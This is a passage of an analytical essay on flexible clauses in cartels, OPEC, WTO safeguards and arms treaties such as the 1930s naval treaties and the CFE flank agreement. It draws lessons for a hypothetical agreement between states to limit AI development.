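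*Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013) uses weekly grain prices in Chicago and New York, including prices for future delivery, to separate the changes in demand that the railroads could foresee from those that surprised them. At the same level of current traffic, the railroads' margins over cost were higher when demand was expected to grow and lower when it was expected to shrink, as Haltiwanger and Harrington's model of regular cycles predicts. The price wars followed surprises in New York grain prices. An earlier version, *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2009), specifies that these surprises were unexpected booms.

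The railroad cartel may have adjusted smoothly to a seasonal cycle that everyone understood, but broken down when something unexpected happened. This is encouraging for planned loosening if the parties can see a high-temptation period coming, but discouraging if they can't. However, the finding about margins is less certain than it sounds because it depends on an assumed formula for the railroads' costs. Ellison found no effect of seasonal or cyclical demand on pricing.

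### Factories, petrol stations and supermarkets

A single cartel may be a special case. Domowitz, Hubbard and Petersen (1986), in *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, tested both theories on American manufacturing between 1958 and 1981. From 312 industries, they picked 57 that sold mainly to other businesses and whose four largest firms made more than half of sales. They then looked separately at the 39 with above-average profit margins, since firms that collude should earn more.

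In those 39 industries, annual price growth fell by about 1.3 percentage points when the share of the country's factory capacity in use rose by 10 points. In the other 18, price growth rose by about 1 point, though that estimate is imprecise. The direction of the change in the 39 industries favours Rotemberg and Saloner's model over Green and Porter's, in which prices rise with demand except when a price war breaks out.

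Still, 1.3 points is a small effect, and Domowitz and colleagues found little trace of price wars in either booms or recessions. They calculate that prices could drop by around 40 percent if a typical group of colluding firms went back to competing, but only two of the 39 industries ever had an annual fall of more than 20 percent relative to manufacturing as a whole. Annual data would miss a short price war, though. Prices in the 39 industries were also slow to adjust to anything, and Domowitz and colleagues suspect that this matters more than any response to booms, which is the same problem as with cement.

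Profit margins fit the model less well, since they rose in booms, whereas in the model they fall. Rotemberg and Saloner argue that this is because some labour costs are fixed. Spreading those costs over more output makes margins look better in a boom even if firms are cutting prices relative to the cost of an extra unit. They also make a cruder comparison, using 20 broad industries from 1947 to 1978. Prices tended to fall relative to wages when employment rose in 7 of the 10 more concentrated industries, compared with 3 of the 10 less concentrated ones. With so few industries, this is only weak support.

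Petrol stations allow a sharper test, because their demand follows the seasons and their prices are public. Borenstein and Shepard (1996), in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, studied dozens of American cities. For a given level of current demand, margins were higher when sales were likely to grow the next month, and lower when wholesale costs were likely to rise. Both results are consistent with tacit collusion. Mariuzzo and Walsh present their railroad margins as a repeat of this finding. The petrol study is good evidence that firms hold back more from undercutting each other when they expect higher future profits, which is the half of the model that matters most for an AI agreement.

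Ordinary competition can also lower prices when demand rises, so low prices at those times don't prove collusion. Chevalier, Kashyap and Rossi (2003), in *Why Don't Prices Rise During Periods of Peak Demand?*, examined more than seven years of prices at a Chicago supermarket chain. Products tended to get cheaper at their own seasonal peaks, mostly because the chain accepted a smaller margin. Tuna, for instance, was cheaper during Lent, even though people don't buy more groceries overall then. A better explanation than collusion is that shops advertise discounts on whatever many customers want that week to draw them in.

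Laboratory markets rule out some of these alternatives because the experimenter controls demand. In *Collusion in Growing and Shrinking Markets*, Abbink and Brandts (2009) had pairs of participants set prices in a market that either grew or shrank at a steady rate. Participants colluded more in the shrinking market, although in theory collusion should be easier in the growing one, where there is more future profit to protect. Abbink and Brandts suggest that the prospect of rapidly disappearing profits made people more disciplined. The experiment tested a steady trend rather than a sudden boom, so it does not refute Rotemberg and Saloner, but it casts some doubt on the assumption that people weigh the future as these models require.

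### What lasting cartels changed

If planned loosening works, cartels that used it should have lasted longer. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) reviews many studies of private cartels. The average cartel lifespan ranged from 3.7 to 10 years across the samples it compares. Many cartels collapsed within a year, and a few survived for decades. Cheating broke up some of them, but new competitors and disputes over how to adjust the agreement when conditions changed were greater dangers.

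Research on cartels concludes that those with flexible organisations are more likely to survive. Typically, senior executives set the policy while lower-level managers handled monitoring and routine bargaining. Some cartels also required members that exceeded their quotas to pay a penalty or compensate the others. These arrangements are closer to continual renegotiation than to a rule agreed beforehand. Renegotiation requires a body that meets regularly and has the authority to revise the terms, and members who trust each other enough to keep talking.

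The direction of causation is also uncertain. A cartel that survives for ten years has had ten years to build a good organisation, and Levenstein and Suslow stress that cartels learn over time. Their samples are not random either, since several consist of cartels that prosecutors caught.

On demand itself, the studies they review disagree:

- Legal American export cartels were more likely to end in downturns that they could foresee, while unforeseen changes in demand made no clear difference.
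- Among international cartels between the world wars, departures of demand from its trend made collapse more likely, and mattered more than the structure of the industry.
- German cartels before the First World War survived recessions, but their more successful members grew tired of the restrictions when prosperity returned.
- Bids for American highway contracts fell when employment rose, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model would suggest.
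- In 19 detailed case studies, only the international steel cartel clearly collapsed because of a visible shock to demand.

Levenstein and Suslow read the case studies as evidence that a well-run cartel can survive swings in demand that everyone can see. Rotemberg and Saloner's model also predicts this, but a cartel with patient enough members could survive the same swings while keeping its price fixed.

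The evidence therefore moderately supports a weak form of the pattern. Colluding firms in several unrelated markets seem to hold back less when current demand is high relative to what they expect later. There is much less evidence that they planned this. Most of these tests infer firms' conduct from prices, and the railroads, which economists have studied most closely, look more like a cartel that kept breaking down and recovering. In the clearest cases of cartels deliberately adjusting their terms, they negotiated after conditions had changed.

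### OPEC and the United Arab Emirates

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is closer to an AI agreement in that its members are states and no court can enforce its quotas. Levenstein and Suslow exclude it from their survey because governments also care about economic stability at home and influence abroad. An AI agreement would have the same complication.

OPEC and the wider exporter group OPEC+ measure each member's production cuts from a baseline. A country that invests in new wells wants a higher baseline, since otherwise it has paid for capacity it may not be allowed to use. In July 2021, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) held up an OPEC+ deal until the group agreed to raise the UAE's baseline from about 3.2 million barrels a day to 3.5 million. The UAE won further increases in its permitted output in 2023 and 2024.

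These concessions kept the UAE in OPEC for nearly five years. In April 2026 it announced that it would leave, and it did so on 1 May, after 59 years as a member. The UAE said it wanted to prioritize expanding its capacity, Zawya reports in *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. Atkinson (2026) adds in *The Real Politics Behind UAE’s OPEC Exit* that tensions had been growing for years.

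The timing fits the theory fairly well. The war between Iran and the United States and Israel had begun at the end of February, disrupting supplies and pushing up the price of oil, which made an extra barrel unusually valuable. According to MarineLink's *UAE Oil Exports Rise Since Leaving OPEC* (2026), the UAE pumped 3.9 million barrels a day in September, 15 percent more than in February and 470,000 barrels a day above what its May quota would have allowed. The International Energy Agency puts the September figure at 4.4 million, though the UAE's state oil company disputes the data. Without the UAE, OPEC's share of world crude output could fall from 35 to 31 percent, according to US government figures in Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026).

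The war alone probably does not explain the exit. The UAE's capacity had been growing for years, and its quota left much of that capacity idle even after several increases. Rotemberg and Saloner's remedy is meant for a temptation that comes and goes. When one member's capacity keeps growing, a single concession soon becomes too small, and each new one requires the other members to accept a smaller share of the market. Two countries that limit AI training would have a similar problem if one kept adding chips much faster than the other.

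The other members may also have had little to threaten the UAE with. Saudi Arabia has at times acted as OPEC's enforcer, which requires spare oil that it can ship. In September, all the remaining OPEC+ members in the region except Oman pumped less than their quotas allowed. If the war held them back, they could not have flooded the market in response, and the UAE could leave while prices were high and retaliation was unlikely.

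## Trade agreements that permit higher tariffs when imports surge

Trade agreements are the closest tested parallel to an AI agreement between states. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO), like members of the older General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), promise to keep their tariffs, the taxes they charge on imports, below agreed ceilings. No outside power enforces these promises. A country harmed by a broken promise has to file a formal complaint and then, with the WTO's permission, raise some of its own tariffs in return, according to VoxEU, a site for economic policy research. Because the rules on when tariffs may rise and the records of how governments used them are public, it is easier to tell a planned loosening from a breakdown than it was with cartels.

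### Why a surge makes a tariff tempting

A tariff can make a large country richer at its partners' expense. Its consumers buy less of the taxed good, foreign producers cut their price to keep selling, and the government collects revenue that those producers partly pay for through the lower price. The country also loses because some of its consumers go without goods they would have bought at the untaxed price. For a moderate tariff, the gain is larger than the loss. But if two similar countries both do this, both end up poorer than under free trade.

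*A Theory of Managed Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger 1988, published in a journal in 1990) applies the cartel argument to this temptation. In its model, two countries trade one good. Each country's output varies at random, and both governments see how much the countries would trade under free trade before they set their taxes on imports and exports. If either government exceeds the agreed rate, both return permanently to the rates they would choose without an agreement.

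Let V be the volume of trade without taxes, and let a measure how strongly supply and demand respond to price. A country that imposes its best tariff while its partner keeps trade free gains

V² / 6a.

The temptation therefore quadruples when trade doubles. In a surge, foreign producers take the lower price on more units, and a higher tariff becomes worthwhile. As in the cartel model, the value of future cooperation stays the same whatever happens in the current period, so free trade survives only up to the volume at which the temptation equals that value. Above this cutoff, which Bagwell and Staiger write as V̄, the lowest tax in each country that prevents defection is (V − V̄) / 2a.

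Suppose two countries can sustain free trade only up to a trade volume of 100, and a surge would raise the volume to 140. A country would then gain almost twice as much by defecting as future cooperation is worth to it. The best agreement lets both countries tax the good enough to reduce the volume to 120, where neither would gain by raising the tax further. Trade still rises above 100, but by half as much as it would under free trade. The permitted tax is about a fifth of the tariff that a country would impose if it broke a free-trade agreement. In a trade war, the volume would fall to 70.

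A surge of a given size requires a larger tariff in an industry where imports are usually steady than in one where they fluctuate widely. The benefits of cooperation grow faster than the volume of trade, so countries have more to lose from a breakdown in cooperation where volumes sometimes become very large.

If countries limit the quantity of trade instead of taxing it, the country with the tighter limit collects the whole gap between the two countries' prices. A mild joint limit doesn't reduce the gain from setting a tighter one, so the permitted volume has to drop abruptly above the cutoff. Similarly, no partial limit could hold in the AI example where part of the prize remained however far the limit loosened.

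Haltiwanger and Harrington's objection to the cartel model applies here too, since a surge may begin a long expansion in trade. Bagwell and Staiger answer that governments have short time horizons, so the immediate gain still dominates. That is plausible, but short horizons also make every self-enforcing agreement harder to keep.

### Safeguards and antidumping duties

Bagwell and Staiger cite the GATT's safeguards article, Article XIX, as an explicit version of their idea. It lets a country raise a tariff above its ceiling when unforeseen developments bring in so many imports that they cause or threaten serious injury to domestic producers. Mahlstein and Schropp (2007), in *The optimal design of trade policy flexibility in the WTO*, describe it as a partial and temporary withdrawal from earlier concessions, which is much narrower than leaving the treaty.

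The WTO's Agreement on Safeguards, which took effect in 1995, normally limits a tariff imposed in response to an import surge to four years, or eight with an extension. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2005) highlights two other terms. A country that meets certain criteria owes its partners no compensation for the first three years. Once the tariff ends, the country must wait as long as the tariff lasted before protecting the same industry again.

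Antidumping duties have a different official purpose, which Tabakis and Zanardi give as removing the harm that dumping does. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its normal value, usually its price at home. To impose the duties, a government must find both dumping and injury to its own producers, but not a surge in imports. The duties apply to particular exporting countries, whereas a safeguard normally covers imports from everywhere. Antidumping duties expire after five years unless a review concludes that dumping and injury would probably continue or return, and a government can renew them more than once.

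Many economists doubt that antidumping duties have much to do with unfair pricing. VoxEU quotes one who called antidumping "ordinary protection with a good public relations program". If they are right, the duties may work as a second escape clause, with easier conditions than the official one.

### What the United States did from 1997 to 2006

Bown and Crowley (2013), in *Self-Enforcing Trade Agreements*, were the first to test whether governments use these duties as the theory predicts. Their data covered American trade with 49 countries in 283 manufacturing industries, a total of 82,341 combinations of country, industry and year. For each, they recorded whether the United States opened an investigation that ended in an antidumping tariff, and how fast imports had grown the year before.

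New duties were rare, with a 0.17 percent chance in a typical case. The table shows how that chance changes when one characteristic rises by one standard deviation, a measure of how widely a quantity varies, and the others stay at their averages.

| What rises by one standard deviation | Chance of a new duty | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of imports in the previous year | 0.23% | +35% |
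| How little supply and demand respond to price | 0.32% | +88% |
| How much import growth usually varies | 0.04% | −76% |

All three results are in the direction that Bagwell and Staiger's model predicts. The second follows because a tariff enriches a country by lowering the price foreign producers receive. If those producers cannot easily cut back their sales and domestic buyers cannot easily do without the good, that price falls a lot and little trade is lost. The third matches the prediction that surges matter more where they are unusual.

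The result for import growth is the most reliable. It is larger, at 50 percent, among America's ten largest trading partners. It also remains statistically significant under a stricter calculation that allows for hidden similarities within industries and within countries, while the result for variability does not. Adding safeguard tariffs to the analysis, including those the United States placed on about $5 billion of steel imports in 2002, changes the overall results little.

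China, which accounted for 2.5 percent of the cases but 44 percent of the duties, is a partial exception. When Bown and Crowley looked at China alone and measured a surge by the growth in China's share of the American market, they could not distinguish the effect from zero.

None of this proves that the duties preserved the agreement, because the data contain no episodes that show whether the United States would have broken its WTO commitments without them. The link with import growth also has a simpler explanation. A surge hurts domestic firms, which ask for protection, and the law offers it to industries that can show injury, so the same pattern would appear even if the government never thought about preventing a trade war.

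Bown and Crowley tried to separate the two explanations by adding measures of political influence, such as an industry's number of workers and how far a few firms dominate it. Their main results held, though employment mattered about as much as the strongest of the theory's own variables. The result for supply and demand is harder to put down to lobbying, since, as VoxEU notes, no WTO rule tells governments to consider how buyers and sellers respond to price. But it is also the result that shrinks most, from 97 percent to 22 percent, once they account for steel and chemicals, two industries that receive a disproportionate share of the duties. (Those two figures cover safeguards as well as antidumping.)

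The size of the duties also fits the theory poorly. The duties the United States imposed averaged about 90 percent, which looks more like an attempt to shut a product out than the smallest increase that would keep a government in the agreement.

### Whether a way out leads countries to promise more

Flexible terms may also attract reluctant signatories, as Helfer argues, and lead governments to accept stricter commitments. In *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, Kucik and Reinhardt (2008) tested this by comparing countries with and without a domestic antidumping law, which a government needs before it can impose antidumping duties. Joining the WTO also makes a country more likely to pass such a law, so they corrected for this reverse effect. Countries with a law were still significantly more likely to join, accepted tighter ceilings on their tariffs, and charged lower tariffs in practice.

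Moore and Zanardi (2009) reported less encouraging results in *Does antidumping use contribute to trade liberalization in developing countries?* In 23 developing countries from 1988 to 2004, they found no support for the idea that antidumping duties act as a safety valve that lets tariff cuts continue. Both findings could be right, because Kucik and Reinhardt measured the right to use an escape clause and Moore and Zanardi measured its use. A government may commit to more liberalization because it has an escape clause, and then liberalize no faster after using it.

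Escape clauses did not stop the United States from going outside the rules. In April 2025 it announced tariffs on almost all its trading partners, at rates that did not depend on an import surge in any industry. Neither the safeguards article nor the antidumping rules cover such tariffs. China raised its own tariffs in response, while most other countries negotiated or held back, and through 2025 they largely kept applying their agreed tariffs to one another. The system therefore survived among most of its members but did little to restrain the most powerful one.

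Enforcement was already weak because the United States had blocked the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body, which has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* attributes some of the difficulty of sustaining cooperation among the major traders to weaker flexibility mechanisms. That may be partly right, but the United States had used antidumping duties heavily for decades, so a lack of flexibility is unlikely to be the main cause. Planned loosening can help a government that wants the agreement to last and needs relief in one industry, but it does little for a government that has come to see the whole agreement as a bad deal.

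### A temptation that only one side can see

In the 1988 model, both governments can see the surge. But much of the pressure for tariffs comes from a government's own industries, and its partners may know about this pressure without knowing how strong it is. Bagwell and Staiger's 2005 paper examines how an escape clause works in that case.

They describe political pressure with a number γ, the weight that a government gives to the profits of producers who compete with imports. At γ = 1, those profits count the same as anyone else's gains, and at γ = 1.5 they count for half as much again. Each government's γ changes at random from period to period, and only that government knows it. Left to itself, a government would choose a tariff of

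(8γ − 5) / (4 × (17 − 2γ)).

The tariff that is best for both governments together is

4(γ − 1) / (25 − 4γ).

The second is lower because it reflects the harm to the partner, but it also rises with γ, so some flexibility would benefit both sides.

Suppose the agreement allowed each government the jointly best tariff for whatever pressure it reported. A government whose true γ is 1.25 would be entitled to a tariff of 0.050, on a good that costs about 0.57 under free trade. It would prefer 0.086, which it could get by reporting a γ of 1.42. Almost any government would exaggerate this way, and its partner could not prove it.

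A simpler escape clause, with a low tariff ceiling for normal times and a high one for exceptional times, has the same weakness. The working-paper version of *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger 2004) proves that this is no better than a single ceiling. Any government that wants to exceed the low ceiling declares the times exceptional and sets any tariff it likes up to the high one, so the low ceiling never constrains anybody.

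Invoking the clause must therefore have some disadvantage for the government, as it does in Rosendorff and Milner's model. One possibility is to require a government that invokes it to charge exactly the high tariff. A government under moderate pressure would not want a tariff that high, so it would not invoke the clause. WTO rules do not work this way because they set only upper limits on tariffs.

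An agreement could also require a government to pay its partner an amount that rises with its tariff. If governments are patient enough, each will then charge the jointly best tariff at every level of pressure. The GATT never required cash payments, but it had rough substitutes. A country that used the safeguards article had to offer compensation or risk retaliation. Countries also made deals in which the exporter limited its own sales and kept the higher price, which amounted to a payment from the importing country. The WTO banned those deals and waived compensation for the first three years of a safeguard. Bagwell and Staiger see these changes as a reason for caution because they reduced the penalty for abusing the clause.

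The compulsory wait before a country can protect the same industry again may make up for some of that, because a government that expects to need the clause later has a reason to save it. Bagwell and Staiger show that such a wait can leave both governments better off than a single tariff ceiling would, if the governments are patient, the high ceiling is only slightly above the low one, and all levels of pressure are about equally likely.

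A required wait between uses of the clause deters false claims less well when real emergencies are rare. Suppose that using the clause in an emergency is worth 10 to a country, that the discount factor is 0.9 per period, and that no country can use the clause in two consecutive periods. If emergencies occur in 30% of periods, a country that uses the clause loses about 2.1 by being unable to use it in the next period, so it will not make a false claim that would gain it less than that. If emergencies occur in 5% of periods, the loss is only about 0.4.

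### When it is better not to ask

*Collusion and Price Rigidity* (Athey, Bagwell and Sanchirico, 2004) finds that getting honest reports can require the parties to give up so much that they do better with rigid terms. The setting is again a cartel, but now each firm's costs change at random every period and only the firm itself knows them. Prices are public. The group would profit most if the firm with the lowest costs in each period made all the sales.

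For a cartel's low-cost firms to make the sales, they would have to charge less than its high-cost firms. But a high-cost firm could then take sales by pretending its costs were low and charging the low price. The cartel can discourage this by making the low price very low or by following it with a price war, but both reduce profits. Athey and colleagues prove that if prices must reflect every difference in costs, the cartel earns no more than it would without an agreement. For patient firms and a broad class of cost patterns, the best arrangement is for every firm to charge the same price regardless of its costs, with no price wars. This wastes money whenever a high-cost firm makes a sale, but it gives firms no reason to lie about their costs.

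This result is consistent with Rotemberg and Saloner's, despite the apparent conflict, because the two differ in who can see the temptation. When everyone can see it, the terms can adjust without anybody having to report anything, but adjusting them invites false claims if only the tempted party can see it.

A fixed price holds only if firms are patient enough, because the firm with the lowest costs has the most to gain by undercutting it. If firms are slightly too impatient for a fixed price to hold, and very low costs are rare enough, the best agreement includes what Athey and colleagues call an escape clause, which lets a firm with exceptionally low costs cut its price without retaliation. The cut has to be large, so that only a firm with such costs would want to make it. For example, with two firms, customers who will pay up to 10, and a lowest possible cost of 4, the price falls from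 10 to about 7. When demand also varies and everyone can see it, these cuts may be needed only in booms.

The case for rigidity also depends on treating all the firms alike. Athey and colleagues note that a cartel can do better if it tracks individual members and gives a firm that admits to high costs a bigger share of later sales. That takes close organisation and a lot of communication, which two rival governments might find difficult.

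### A breakthrough that one laboratory keeps to itself

A surge in imports appears in customs records, but a new way of training AI systems might be known to only a few dozen people in one laboratory. An agreement that loosened its limits near a breakthrough might therefore have to rely on what that laboratory or its government reported.

In the earlier example of two states, full restraint failed near a capability threshold, but a restraint of 0.44 held. That calculation assumed both states could tell when a threshold was near. Suppose instead that only one can, and that the limit loosens when that state says a threshold is near.

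If a report loosens the terms only for the state that makes it, each state will make one in every period. In an ordinary period, the reporting state could openly do 56 percent of what the agreement forbids while its partner held back fully, gaining about 1.1 at no risk. Once both states always do this, actual restraint is 0.44 and the value of the future is only 1.8. A state near a threshold still gains more than that by cheating, about 3.6, so the agreement collapses.

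If a report frees both states, a state no longer gains by making a false one. It loses more than half the benefit of mutual restraint and gets no advantage over its partner. But a state with a real breakthrough then has a reason not to report it. If it reports the breakthrough, it gets 0.44 in the current period and future cooperation worth about 3.56, or 4 in total. If it stays silent and cheats while its partner still holds back fully, it gets 9, even if it loses all cooperation afterwards.

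Concealment is probably a bigger problem for an AI agreement than exaggeration, because a laboratory with a breakthrough may gain most if nobody knows about it. A government has to impose a tariff openly, so it gains by claiming the relief that a trade agreement allows.

The limits that Bagwell and Staiger propose are meant to deter exaggeration and do little to prevent concealment. Requiring a state to shut down some of its chips whenever it used the clause would deter false claims of a breakthrough, but it would also give a state with a real breakthrough more reason to hide it. A waiting period between uses would not restrain a state that expects its breakthrough to be decisive, because that state would not need the clause again. Making the laboratory disclose its method would expose a false claim, but it would also take away most of what an honest laboratory could gain by coming forward.

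A trigger is therefore more likely to work if it depends on something both sides can observe, such as the results of joint inspectors' tests on each country's best models. Such a trigger would miss a breakthrough that a laboratory hid from the inspectors. For hidden breakthroughs, a rigid limit looks better than a clause that relies on a country to admit them, as long as the parties can resist the temptation to break the limit. In the example, they can resist only if inspectors would find a secret programme early enough to halve what a cheater gains.

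## Three arms treaties: limits that rose by rule, by renegotiation, and not at all

The naval treaties of the 1930s had "escalator" clauses that released the parties from certain limits if shipbuilding by a country outside the agreement threatened their security. The limits could depend on what other countries were building because large warships are hard to hide. Two later arms treaties had no such rule. When Russia said in the 1990s that it could not accept part of the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), the parties renegotiated it. When the United States wanted to amend the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, Russia refused, and the United States withdrew.

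Politics changed so much in all three cases that none is a clean test of planned loosening. But the records are good enough to tell who wanted looser limits, when they got them, and how much restraint was left.

### The escalator clause of 1930

In 1922 the five main naval powers agreed in Washington to limit the number and size of their battleships. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, which they signed in London in 1930, added limits on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. France and Italy stayed out of that part, so it bound only the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan.

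Britain did not want to be held to its limit while France and Italy were in a naval race in the Mediterranean. According to the New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936), the three countries added Article 21 as an afterthought, mainly for this reason. If a party decided that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security, it could exceed its limit in any category, but had to tell the others by how much and why. They could then make a proportionate increase in the same category, and nobody's approval was needed.

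Britain used the clause in July 1936, announcing that it would keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers it was due to scrap by the end of the year. This put it 27 percent above its limit. Other European countries had started or planned more than 70 submarines, and Britain had only 27 new destroyers coming to replace 117 old ones. The United States said it would "very reluctantly" keep the same amount, and Japan also announced an increase.

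Japan wanted to keep extra submarines as well as destroyers. The United States suggested that Japan invoke Article 21 itself, and Japan agreed in December. According to the *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*, Japan cited the needs of national defence in the current international situation. It did not mention the ships of any country outside the treaty, which were supposed to be the trigger. The United States still accepted that Japan was the sole judge of its own security, as long as it used the clause. According to the newspaper report *Naval Freedom*, Japan kept 15,000 tons of old submarines. This put it 28 percent over its limit.

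The trigger therefore did little to control who used the clause. Because the parties could match each other's increases, a British problem in the Mediterranean also led to extra American and Japanese ships, and the New Zealand Herald feared a faster naval race in the Pacific. The damage was small, since these ships already existed and the tonnage limits expired on 31 December 1936. A similar matching right in an AI agreement could do more harm, because new models would spread the effects of one country's exemption much faster than old destroyers did.

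### Japan's departure and the 45,000-ton battleship

In the 1922 Washington treaty, Japan accepted a battleship fleet three-fifths the size of the American or British fleet, but by the mid-1930s it wanted equality. In December 1934 it gave the two years' notice required to end the treaty. It walked out of the next naval conference on 15 January 1936 (date from the U.S. State Department's *List of Papers*).

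The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty that March without Japan or Italy. The chief American delegate, Davis (1936), in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis*, regretted both absences and the lack of any cut in total tonnage. The new *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament* mostly limited the size and guns of individual ships. Battleships could not exceed 35,000 tons. The treaty was to last until the end of 1942, and it contained several separate ways to loosen its terms:

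- The limit on battleship guns was 14 inches, but it would rise to 16 inches if any country that had signed the Washington treaty failed to accept it by April 1937.
- Under Article 25, if an outsider authorized, built or bought a ship beyond the limits, a party could exceed them for the rest of the treaty's life. It first had to give notice and spend three months in talks aimed at keeping the departure as small as possible.
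- Article 26 covered any other change of circumstances that affected a party's security. It allowed a departure only from that year's building plans, and a party could not invoke it because another party was building within the limits.
- Under Article 24, a party at war could suspend any of its obligations.

Japan refused the 14-inch limit, so the limit rose to 16 inches. The trigger worked without any argument because it depended only on whether Japan had accepted the limit by a set date.

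Article 25 was harder to apply. Time reported that in early 1938 the three countries heard that Japan was building 46,000-ton battleships and asked whether this was true. Japan would not say. According to the newspaper report *Details Refused*, it added that its silence gave them no logical reason to assume it was building such ships.

*Memorandum by the Chief of the Division of European Affairs (Moffat)* describes a disagreement among American officials about what to do. The Navy wanted to act alone and free itself from the limits on every type of ship. Davis wanted to act with Britain and lift only the limits that the United States planned to exceed. He thought that going further would make a future disarmament treaty much harder to negotiate. He also doubted that anyone could certify, as Article 25 required, that Japan had authorized or built the ships.

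Secretary of State Hull (1938) admitted on 8 March, in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom (Johnson)*, that there was "no completely convincing evidence". A few days later, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, he argued that Japan's refusal to give information left the parties no alternative but to accept the reports they had received. The talks went ahead under Article 25.

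The reports were right about Japan, though the ships were much larger than reported. In November 1937 Japan had laid down the battleship Yamato, which displaced over 60,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. An AI agreement could adopt Hull's reasoning as a rule, so that an outsider's refusal to admit inspectors would itself be a trigger for loosening the limits. Secrecy would then no longer protect the outsider, but the parties could also loosen their limits because of a false rumour.

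The United States at first wanted no upper limit on battleships. Britain wanted one, and in May Hull told the American ambassador that Washington had agreed to a limit largely because of the British arguments. Washington would accept no limit below 45,000 tons, and the alternative was complete freedom for everyone. On 30 June the three countries signed a protocol that raised the limit to 45,000 tons and left the gun limit at 16 inches. According to Hansard (1938), the minister in charge of the British navy told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure on which they could agree. Britain would build nothing above 40,000 tons for the time being, and hoped that other European powers would do the same.

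The parties had agreed in advance, through the escalator clause, that they could drop the old limit, but they negotiated the new one under pressure, and the country under the most pressure got the limit it asked for.

The clause preserved a common ceiling for the United States, Britain and France, which Italy joined in December 1938 (*Protocol modifying the Treaty of the 25th March, 1936*, 1938). It also preserved the parties' duty to tell each other the details of each ship before they began building it. But it preserved neither between the United States and Japan, where the danger was greater. Britain and the United States risked little by showing restraint toward each other. *Strength of Navies*, a 1938 newspaper report, carried the view that Britain had no reason to match bigger American battleships, since the British public had long found war with America inconceivable.

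Germany was a more serious rival to Britain, and it signed a similar protocol on the same day. But it was already building two battleships of more than 41,000 tons, which it had declared as 35,000, and the higher limit made their true size legal. In April 1939 Germany renounced its naval agreement with Britain altogether (*Memorandum from His Majesty's Government Replying to the German Memorandum*, 1939).

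If the 35,000-ton limit had been rigid, the United States would probably have broken it rather than face much larger Japanese ships. The clause let it exceed the limit lawfully, after three months of talks, and accept a new ceiling. That ceiling may have restrained the US Navy a little, because the Navy designed battleships of about 60,000 tons once the Second World War had made the treaty irrelevant, although the war also gave it new reasons to want larger ships. Fighting began in Europe 14 months after the protocol, so it is unclear how long the ceiling would otherwise have lasted.

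The pressure in 1938 came from outside the agreement, unlike a boom in the cartel model. Japan made it riskier for the parties to stay within the limit, and they could not change what Japan built by loosening their own limits. This kind of loosening can keep members in an agreement, but the agreement may still not restrain the country they are worried about.

### The flank limits in the CFE Treaty

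NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact signed the CFE Treaty in November 1990. It limited each alliance to 20,000 tanks, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles and 20,000 artillery pieces in Europe, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes*. These limits were demanding, and by the end of 1996 the parties had eliminated more than 50,000 pieces of heavy equipment and carried out over 2,700 inspections, according to the U.S. Senate's *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty* (1997).

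The treaty set extra limits for the "flanks", the northern and southern edges of the area it covered. Norway and Turkey worried that the Soviet Union would move the forces it was withdrawing from central Europe to their borders. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia inherited flank limits that covered more than half of its European territory, including the North Caucasus.

Russia began to argue in early 1993 that the flank limits left it too few forces to deal with its security problems in the region. It went to war in Chechnya, inside the southern flank, in December 1994. When the deadline for meeting all the treaty's limits passed in November 1995, Russia was far above the flank limits.

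NATO rejected some of Russia's claims, but conceded that the borders had changed and that Russia's limit on armoured vehicles in the flanks was low. In September 1995 it proposed a compromise, and all 30 parties adopted an agreement based on it on 31 May 1996. The agreement kept the numerical limits but shrank the flank zone. Several Russian regions, including Pskov in the north and Volgograd and Astrakhan in the south, would leave the zone and come under looser limits. This let NATO maintain that it had not raised any flank limit.

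This greatly increased what Russia could keep in the original, larger flank zone. The 1996 holdings in the table and the cuts due by 1999 come from the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Reaches Agreement on CFE* (1996).

| Russian equipment in the original flank zone | Limit under the 1990 treaty | Held in 1996 | Limit from 31 May 1999 | Cut from 1996 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 1,300 | 1,897 | 1,800 | 5% |
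| Armoured combat vehicles | 1,380 | 4,397 | 3,700 | 16% |
| Artillery pieces | 1,680 | 2,422 | 2,400 | 1% |

Russia also promised not to exceed its 1996 levels in the meantime. The agreement limited how many armoured vehicles Russia could gather in any one region that left the zone, and added inspections and more frequent reports. Russia's overall ceiling for Europe did not change.

This loosening came more than three years after Russia first complained and six months after it missed the deadline. Russia was therefore already in breach while it bargained, and it got most of what it wanted. Other countries hiding violations could have concluded that a breach helps win looser terms. The Clinton administration tried to limit the precedent by insisting that Russia was still legally in violation until the new map took effect, in May 1997.

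A refusal would probably have gone worse for NATO. Russia was fighting a war in the region and would most likely have stayed in breach rather than withdraw its forces to comply with a treaty built around two alliances, one of which no longer existed. According to the State Department's report to Clinton, some people in Russia and Ukraine were already calling the treaty outdated. The agreement gave NATO a fixed ceiling, a deadline and more inspectors in place of an open-ended violation.

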